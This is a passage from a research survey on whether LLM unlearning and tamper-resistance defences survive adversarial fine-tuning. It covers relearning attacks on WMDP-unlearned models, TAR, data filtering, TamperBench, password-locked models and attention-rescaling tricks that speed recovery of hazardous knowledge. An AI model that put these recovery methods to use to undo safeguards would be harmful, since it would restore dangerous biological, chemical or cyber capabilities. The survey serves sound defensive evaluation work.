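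Attackers also differ in the text they train on, which might be some of the forget set, other text on the same subject, or only unrelated text. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that even the format of the text can matter. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so that relearning any part of it disables the mechanism for the rest. Their method splits the forget set into parts A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If the suspicion is right, this should create several mechanisms, and relearning C should not disable the one that suppresses A.

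They tested this with RMU on Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP questions. The layered model scored 26% on A, about what guessing would give, after the attacker trained on multiple-choice questions from C, and 36% after the attacker trained on raw text about C. Training on B gave 31% with questions and 44% with raw text. For ordinary RMU, raw text recovered about five points more than questions on average. For SimNPO, there was no consistent difference between raw text and questions.

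A tester who used only multiple-choice questions might have concluded that A was gone. Some of the extra score may come from facts in the raw text. Qian and colleagues also used only one set of training settings, so a better-tuned attack might recover more.

### Training against simulated attacks

Developers have tried two main ways of making fine-tuning attacks slower. One is to rehearse the attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats these steps 750 times:

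1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR minimises

λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over simulated attacks and the two constants set the balance. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 updates would be very expensive. TAR treats the change made by the attack as a constant, computes the adjustment at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

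Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for L_TR, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, but the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few updates and then came back down. Rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many tokens, worked better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and type of fine-tuning, and ran for 500 updates by default. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, averaged over the attacks, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

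| Subject | No defence | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | MMLU, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These results are much better than RMU's, and they cover attacks nearly eight times as long as those used in training. But they are averages, and an attacker can choose the most effective attack. We would see an average of 35.2% on biosecurity if about four of the 26 attacks restored everything and the rest restored nothing. The real pattern is probably less extreme, though Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in training. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge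 score by between 7 and 13 points.

### Filtering the training data

The other approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 9.5% of the total. A weaker filter passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

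Choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology section, so O'Brien and colleagues kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test on 1,076 questions from the same section, many of them among the 868. In this test, they presented each answer to the model separately and compared the probabilities it assigned.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same biology forget set for 10,000 updates of 16 sequences each, with up to 2,048 tokens per sequence, or 305 million tokens in total. They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA, at a single learning rate. The filtered models stayed more resistant throughout than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to turn its activations for harmful text away from their original directions. They estimate that filtering withstood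 over ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defences added after training.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly disabled circuit breaking, so an attacker would not have needed biology papers, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could find the answer in the passage, while the circuit-broken ones often failed to. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

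A budget of 305 million tokens is large for this literature, but it is about 0.06% of the tokens the models were trained on. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor per hour. O'Brien and colleagues tried few settings, and in a later reanalysis Rosati and colleagues dispute whether the missing data explains the resistance.

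### Claims under outside testing

Defences have usually looked weaker once other people attacked them. Casper and colleagues observe in their review that developers often report resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Ordinary unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps.

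Part of that gap may come from the units. At 16 examples per update, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes it look much worse for the developers than the review's wording does. The review's broader point doesn't depend on the units. It says that even methods designed to resist tampering withstand at most several hundred steps, and that the more durable ones tend to damage knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments partly because two outside groups had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and degraded the model.

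TamperBench is an attempt to standardise such tests. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and used an automated search to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced badly damaged models. One Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

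The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. The published TAR model scored about 0.76, slightly better than the 0.88 of the undefended Llama it came from. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Llama's 45%. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

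TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not whether it still has dangerous knowledge. A model that has stopped refusing entirely may still lack that knowledge, so the benchmark does not refute the WMDP results in the table above. TAR's developers had also found it weaker at protecting refusals. In their tests, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time after fine-tuning, against 73% for the ordinary safeguard. TamperBench did not test filtered models.

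The verdict on a defence can depend heavily on the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weak LoRA attack, which used at most 64 updates and data with 2% harmful examples. One of the defences, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. They then attacked the same defended models with full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, and every score was 0.82 or higher.

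The budget also includes the 40 trials. If each trial ran for 500 updates, the attacker would have used 20,000 updates to find one run of 500. Someone who copies another person's published settings needs only the last run.

### Comparing methods at a fixed budget

Researchers comparing many methods often test each with the same modest attack. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) fine-tuned each unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001 and trained for five epochs in batches of four, with a cap of 500 updates. If each document counts as one example, the training takes about 63 updates, well below the cap. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* processed more than 600 times as many sequences.

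Five methods, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO, regained between 6 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, with RMU regaining 27. Three others regained almost nothing because they had barely changed the model, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. The last three also regained at most about one point, but they had ruined the model's ability to handle ordinary text. Recovered accuracy alone therefore barely distinguishes methods that removed nothing from methods that ruined the model.

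Ataee and Triantafillou say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and that they are interested in the order of the methods at this budget. But the order may change at another budget. Suppose model P's loss on the forgotten material starts at 2 and falls by 1% with each update, while model Q's starts at 4 and falls by 3%. After 20 updates, P's loss is 1.64 and Q's is 2.18, so Q looks better protected. The two are level after about 34 updates. Q reaches a loss of 0.5 after 69 updates and P after 138, so a tester who stopped at 20 would recommend the model from which an attacker can recover the material in half as many updates.

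Scores at release can mislead in the same way. The gradient-sealing study started from a model that had never been trained on certain fictitious TOFU authors, applied unlearning methods to it as a precaution, and then trained it on facts about those authors. It measured extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a short opening to complete an answer. Extraction strength rose from 0.032 to 0.257 for the RMU version and from 0.112 to 0.326 for the NPO version. The low starting scores did not prevent this learning because they describe the model's current answers, and the speed of an attack depends on how strongly new examples can change those answers.

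### A recovery curve

It would be more informative to test several budgets and plot the results. For a budget b, let

R(b) = the highest score on held-out questions about the forgotten material, over all attacks tried that cost at most b and keep ordinary performance above a stated floor

The horizontal axis could show tokens or computing time, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that 50 updates and 10,000 updates fit on the same plot. Forget-set text, related text and unrelated text each need a separate curve, because they represent attackers with different resources. The budget should include failed trials, unless the attacker could have found the settings elsewhere.

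The left end of the curve, where b is zero, gives the result of the ordinary test with no fine-tuning. The recovery time for a chosen score is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches that score, among the attacks tried. If the curve never reaches it, a developer can claim only that the recovery time exceeds the largest budget tested. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget is a bad sign, even if it is below the chosen score.

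Two comparison curves make the plot much easier to interpret. One is a flat line for the model before unlearning, which shows how much there was to recover. The other comes from a reference model that never learned the material, attacked in the same way. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 50% after 200 updates and the reference model needs 2,000. The attacker has saved 1,800 updates, presumably because something remained in the weights. If both need 2,000, the attack's eventual success is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

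*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes close to this. It has models unlearn 10% of a dataset, fine-tunes them on a random tenth of the unlearned data, and plots extraction strength throughout, alongside a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. The reference model's extraction strength stays low. For RMU, extraction strength rebounds sharply with the usual way of computing updates and less so with the paper's own method. NPO combined with the paper's method stays close to the reference throughout. However, the study pairs each way of computing updates with its own optimiser, so an attacker free to try both might narrow the difference.

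Drawing the curve properly requires separate runs for short budgets, not just the scores saved during one long run. Many attacks, including Ataee and Triantafillou's, gradually lower the learning rate to zero over their planned length, so a model 63 updates into a 500-update run differs from one at the end of a run planned to last 63. The extra runs take a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which models will recover quickly. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between how accessible the forgotten knowledge is before the attack, by its measure, and the number of steps needed to recover it. A tester could use this measure to decide which models to attack first, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace the attacks.

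The measured curve is a lower limit no matter how many runs a tester does, because adding another attack to the set can only raise R(b) or leave it unchanged.

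## How can recovered knowledge be told apart from knowledge the attack supplies?

Enough fine-tuning can teach a subject to any model, so a successful attack does not by itself show that the information was still there. Probes have the same problem. Testing a probe on new records guards against memorised noise, but a probe with enough training examples can also learn a rule that the network never represented. For example, given 100,000 labelled words, it could learn which words are nouns from activations that only identify each word.

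### What an attack can bring with it

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this affects real evaluations. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, so its training data could not have included TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on questions they describe as being about different people. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although there was nothing to recover. The questions presumably share clues, such as names that suit a birthplace or right answers written in a recognisable style.

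They argue that prompts can also supply answers. A GCG string of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can encode 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. An earlier attack with such a string scored about 55% on some 1,300 WMDP biology questions. Each question has four options, so specifying a correct answer takes 2 bits, and specifying that many takes about 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. The string was therefore long enough to encode the answers. But the attackers used fewer than ten questions to search for it, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to the rest.

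In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a one-billion-weight Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions. They used seven questions to search for a prompt on this copy, then gave the prompt to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the prompt carried answers over from the trained copy or helped a small model cope with multiple-choice questions and show what it already knew.

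How much knowledge an attack appears to recover also depends on the answer format. With a GCG prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable option letter as the answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks also restored the letter score to about its original level, while the score based on the probability of each answer's full text recovered much less, particularly after NPO. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and set an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information attackers may put into the model.

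Some attacks supply so little information that they are unlikely to have taught the model the knowledge it shows afterwards. Feng and colleagues cite one in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a general test. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

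I(U(θ); Y) = 0

After a model unlearns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger approximate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one gives no help with the last.
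2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, T and V, and fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask the model about V.

If the model can now answer questions about V, the attack did not supply the answers, because T does not contain them. Training on T presumably undid whatever was stopping the model from answering.

The experiments used the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and four sets of facts: the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of unrelated MMLU subjects, WMDP questions, and random birthdays for random names. The WMDP set was filtered from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove duplicates and questions that drew on the same knowledge. The model had never seen the birthdays, so it was fine-tuned to learn them. For each set, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions, and the result was tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, GradDiff and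 training on wrong answers, each tuned to reduce accuracy on material the model should keep by at most 5%.

They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

Because the original model gets the same training, practice with the question format does not count as recovered knowledge. For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance. Still, most of the knowledge evidently survived. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dates, accuracy after the attack stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce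 accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so the other two methods may have removed nearly everything that this attack could find.

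In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack recovered most of the birthdays because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake, it no longer did. Based on this single dataset, they suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the network than facts from pretraining and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more effective than it is.

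Testing with disjoint facts answers the injection critique only if the facts really are disjoint. The Phi-1.5 experiment shows that questions about different people may not be. Researchers can check this by attacking a model that lacks the facts, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays. A comparable model that had never read about the twentieth century would be much harder to find, so for the other facts the test depends on careful selection. The test is also hard to extend to skills, because someone who relearns half of programming can work out much of the other half.

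A low score on V does not prove removal either, because an unlearning method that hid each fact by a separate mechanism might keep V hidden even after training on T. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays and keep the others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. Other ways of hiding facts might resist the attack better.

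Newer methods do much better on the test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied it to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with these results in percent:

| Method | V after unlearning | V after training on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
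| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the few directions in which activations vary most, CIR by editing each update and MCU by changing the loss. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly shifts activations along those few directions, and that relearning easily shifts them back. In their approximation, the share of a change that an attacker reverses in t updates is

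1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. Reversing a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many updates. A score of 31.6% is not far above guessing, but the formula describes slow recovery rather than absence. Xiao and colleagues do offer a further argument that updates along the minor directions tend to cancel out, however long the attack lasts.

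### Counting the bits that fine-tuning adds

An injection budget needs a unit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one that a tester can compute from a training log:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned from the training answers that also applies to new examples.

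Suppose an attacker trains on 100 four-option questions, and the loss per question falls from 2 bits to 0.5. If the loss drops to 0.5 after the first five questions and stays there, the EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the EDL is about 75 bits. Suppose the first attack also saves 1.5 bits on each of 1,000 held-out questions. An attacker cannot supply 1,000 independent answers in 7.5 bits, so the model must already have contained most of them.

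Independence is essential here too, because a few bits are enough to convey a rule such as "choose the longest option", which could help with every question. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point with toy models, where a single example can reveal much about the rule behind the data. They also show that a model makes a burst of early progress as it learns the answer format, which has little to do with new capability. So far, the measure is supported more by theory than by experience with unlearned models.

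### Attacking a reference model

Testers can avoid much of this accounting by running the same attack on a reference model, since whatever the attack supplies should help both models.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearned models with a model retrained without the forgotten data, using image classifiers small enough to retrain. The data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the forgotten pictures were 500 unusual ones of aeroplanes. The retrained model classified about half of these correctly, and several unlearned models scored about the same. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but models unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling rose to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning used none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained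 model's unchanged score shows that the retain set did not teach them indirectly.

When the attacker also had some of the forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained model improved slightly on the rest of them. Without that model as a reference, a tester might have counted this improvement as recovered information.

The method works only when a model retrained without the data does measurably worse on it. The retrained model was almost perfect on typical aeroplanes without having been trained on them, so there was no gap to measure. The method is even harder to apply to language models, because retraining is expensive, it is difficult to decide what to leave out, and the reference model may infer facts that were not in its training data.

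*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows why a reference is useful even for an attack that uses no real data. To make an image classifier recognise a forgotten class again, the attacker feeds random vectors into its last layer, relabels those the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains the layer on them and on vectors it classified confidently. Several unlearned models regained the class this way, but features learned from other classes can be enough to separate a new one. Only some of the unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than retraining without the class did.

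### Removal as indistinguishability from a control

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, make the comparison with a retrained model the definition of unlearning. They borrow the form of a security game from cryptography:

1. The attacker chooses a training set, and a challenger trains a model on it.
2. The attacker sees this original model and chooses a forget set.
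3. The challenger produces an unlearned model from the original, and a control model trained without the forget set.
4. The challenger hands over both in random order, and the attacker guesses which is which.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus ½, so an attacker who wins 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. Unlearning succeeds if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage. In the white-box version, the attacker gets the weights of both models, while in the black-box version, the attacker can only query them.

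This comparison accounts for knowledge the attack supplies. The attacker may fine-tune both models on any data. Fine-tuning that teaches both equally well doesn't help the attacker tell them apart, but if one relearns the forgotten material faster, the attacker can use that difference to win.

Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Attackers won more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class. One of the two scores measured how far a model's outputs were from the original model's, because unlearned models usually stay closer to the original than a control does.

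But winning the game does not show that any forgotten information remains. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass when ordinary training is random. The attacker has the original model and knows the method, so the attacker can run it and see which of the two models matches the result. This would work even if the method had removed every trace of the forget set. Passing is therefore very strong evidence of removal, but a method may fail only because the attacker can tell which procedure produced the model.

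In practice, testers check whether an unlearned model roughly matches a retrained one on selected inputs, and the forget set may be too narrow a selection. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) changed forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the pictures, an unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. Their proof that such disagreements are unavoidable assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which seems pessimistic, but the experiment does not depend on that assumption. *Erased, but Not Gone* recommends also comparing the models' internal representations and checking whether the remaining differences look random or follow a pattern.

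### Shared sentence patterns

Harmless text can bring back forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the text's sentence structure matters more than whether it covers a related topic, which many researchers have assumed is the cause. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. The first contained other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about different people, but in the same form as the forgotten questions ("What is the full name of the author born in …?").

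The questions about different people worked better with all three unlearning methods. In one case, after 50 steps of unlearning, they brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the right people recovered nothing. Yoon and colleagues counted only exact full names, so lucky guesses probably explain little of this.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrasing of the answers. The loss rose more on the words that every answer shares ("The full name of the author is …") than on the names themselves. Training on answers about other authors with the same phrasing then restores that phrasing, and the names return with it. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the suppression was spread more evenly across the words and the names did not return. They tested this with questions in the original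 wording, though, so an attacker who also varied the wording might do better.

The harmless questions did not contain the missing names, so this kind of recovery is still evidence that the information remained in the model. But the finding makes a failed attack harder to interpret. If T and V are worded very differently, training on T may not recover the facts in V even when the model still has them.

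### A secret password

Roger has warned of a case that the disjoint-facts test would miss. In this case, a developer finds a way to make models truly resistant to fine-tuning and uses it to train a model that gives hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a secret password. An attacker without the password could train on T indefinitely and learn nothing about V. The test would indicate that the facts were gone, although anyone with the password could still get them. Comparing the model's answers with a reference model's would not help, because both would fail in the same way. If the developer used the same training without a password, Roger would still worry that the model contained the facts.

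*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show their full ability only when given a password, and tests whether fine-tuning can unlock them without it. In one experiment, the training examples came from a weaker model, Llama-7B. The unlocked model outperformed Llama-7B, so it must have drawn on abilities that Llama-7B lacked. For one task, writing critiques, fine-tuning never matched the performance with the password.

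Deeb and Roger also attacked RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered the facts once they tried a wide enough range of learning rates. Roger expects no defence to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the weights. If that is right, the password case will remain hypothetical.

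## Does removing usable information protect a model whose weights are released?

Even complete removal of information does not guarantee that an attacker with the weights will need many updates to restore a capability. Rosati and colleagues prove this by considering certificates, which are rules that use a measurement of the released model to give a lower bound on the number of updates any attack in a stated family needs. If the measurement is mutual information and the family includes plain gradient descent, no certificate can guarantee a bound higher than one update. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the loss times the learning rate.

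### A model with one weight

Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the answer Y that the attacker wants equal X. The model computes aX, where a is its only weight, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then 0 for both inputs, so its mutual information with Y is zero, as is its V-information for every predictive family.

The attacker's squared loss is ½(aX − Y)², which equals ½(a − 1)² because Y = X and X² = 1. Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one update on a single labelled example, with a learning rate of 1, moves a to 1 and reduces the loss to zero.

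In one sense the removal worked perfectly, because a reference model that had never learned the task could also have a = 0 and would learn just as fast. The attacker's example supplies the one bit the model lacked, that the answer has the same sign as the input. But a developer who fears misuse has little reason to care whether the attacker recovered the capability or taught it from scratch. Removal may also be unnecessary for safety, since Deeb and Roger point out that making the information sufficiently hard to reach could be enough.

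The input in this example nearly gives away the answer, but Rosati and colleagues extend the example to a layer that computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features from a pretrained network. Setting W to zero makes the output constant, which removes all information about Y. But a small change to an entry of W still changes the output in proportion to the matching feature, exactly as it did before the erasure. The layer therefore responds to training as the original would, and useful features make the task easy to relearn.

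Usable information depends on the function the model computes now, while recovery depends on how that function changes with the weights. A model with two weights, a and b, shows the difference more clearly. Suppose it computes abX, with the same target, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The slope of the loss is b(ab − 1) with respect to a and a(ab − 1) with respect to b.

- Released at (a, b) = (0, 1), the model has slopes of −1 and 0. One update with a learning rate of 1 takes it to (1, 1), where the loss is zero.
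- Released at (0, 0), it has two slopes of zero, so gradient descent never moves it.

Both versions output 0 for every input, so no measure of information in the output can distinguish them. But the second version isn't safe, because an attacker can set b to 1 by hand, which leaves the output unchanged, and then train as before.

Rosati and colleagues also tested intermediate cases on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and added a classifier whose first part computed A(sBh), where h is the model's activation, B is a fixed table of weights and s is a constant. They released every version with A = 0, so none contained any information about a news article's topic at that point, and then trained only A. With s = 1, accuracy usually passed 70% after the first update. Passing 70% took 11 updates with s = 0.125, about 306 with s = 0.02, and more than the 500 allowed with s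 = 0.015.

These differences disappear if the attacker adjusts the learning rate. Training with scale s and learning rate η is equivalent to training with scale 1 and learning rate ηs², so dividing the original learning rate by s² makes the attack fast again. A tester who kept the learning rate fixed would have reported resistance that existed only because of that choice.

### Rescaling without changing the function

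Ordinary networks have a similar freedom. Suppose a function depends on two weights, q and k, only through their product, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. The slopes for q and k are then gk and gq, so a small update with learning rate η changes the product by about −ηg(q² + k²). At (1, 1), q² + k² is 2. At (8, 1/8), the product is the same but q² + k² is about 64, so the function changes about 32 times as fast. Moving the weights from (8, 1/8) to (1, 1) therefore slows training by a factor of about 32.

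Language models compute products of this kind in their attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. An attention head multiplies activations by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and uses only the inner products of the resulting queries and keys. An attacker can multiply W_Q and any query bias by α, and divide W_K and any key bias by α, without changing the inner products or the network's output. This takes one pass through the weights and needs no data.

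In general, let an invertible table A change the weights from θ to Aθ without changing the loss. Gradient descent on the new weights then has the same effect as this update on the old ones:

θ ← θ − η A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes. For the attention tables, the rescaling multiplies query updates by 1/α² and key updates by α². All these versions of the model have the same information in their outputs, so a certificate based on that information must promise the same recovery time for all of them. It can't promise more than the fastest version allows.

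Optimisation researchers use this freedom to speed up ordinary training. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) describes moving the weights to a point with the same loss but a steeper slope at chosen times during training. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) gives convergence guarantees for the method. The effect depends on the optimiser. *ARO* (2026) contrasts teleportation with natural gradient descent, whose updates are unaffected by such changes. For Adam, a common optimiser that divides each slope by a running estimate of its size, the factor should be roughly α instead of α².

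### The filtered models under a rescaled attack

Rosati and colleagues used the attention rescaling to re-examine *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without biology papers resisted 10,000 updates of fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, using plain gradient descent. They made one pass through the questions, four at a time, for 293 updates, and tested the models on another 100 questions. The table gives averages over three runs with the questions in different orders, except for the last column, which gives medians.

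| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With α = 8, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered model did without rescaling. With α = 1/24, the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology papers, learned more slowly than the filtered model did without rescaling. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account.

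The experiment does not establish that much, because it speeds up the filtered model and slows down the unfiltered one but does not test speeding up the unfiltered one. By the argument about certificates, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each, and the unfiltered model might then be ahead again. On new questions, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap. The remaining six points could be chance, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

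The two lowest scores on new questions, 42.7% and 45.3%, are no better than the 46% a model could get by always choosing the longest answer. Training on a few hundred multiple-choice questions could teach a model to do this, so part of the apparent recovery may have nothing to do with biology. The attack was also short, and nobody has reported how rescaling affects an attack as long as the original 10,000 updates. Still, the new results show that a difference in recovery speed needn't reflect missing knowledge, because rescaling produced a larger difference without removing anything.

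Tests with another optimiser also show how much the attacker's settings matter. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned the filtered model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model had reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology when the attack ended after 510 updates. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 updates. Models protected by TAR and RMU passed 60% after about 66 and 23 updates at the higher rate, so filtering still took the most updates to overcome. But TAR and RMU were applied to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may explain some of the difference.

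### A scrubbed BERT

In their other main experiment, Rosati and colleagues used the scrubbed BERT-Tiny mentioned earlier. The scrub targeted the task of distinguishing world news from business news and preserved the model's performance on sport and science news. After the scrub, the model's last layer had slightly less V-information about the target task than a randomly initialised network.

The scrubbed model took 252 updates on average to reach 75% accuracy with a loss below 0.5, while the random network had not done so after 1,000. If V-information predicted recovery, the random network should have been at least as easy to attack. But the comparison of V-information depends on which layer is measured. The scrubbed model had more than the random network in its initial word vectors (0.26 bits against 0.20) and in the first layer (0.22 against 0.20).

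For one of the scrubbed copies, Rosati and colleagues then rescaled the attention tables with α = 32. Recovery took 25 updates instead of 280. Rescaling did not change the outputs or activations, so it did not change the V-information either. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from a single run at each scale. The attacker could choose among three learning rates, and the largest, 0.003, worked best in both cases, so a larger rate might have shortened the 280-update attack without rescaling.

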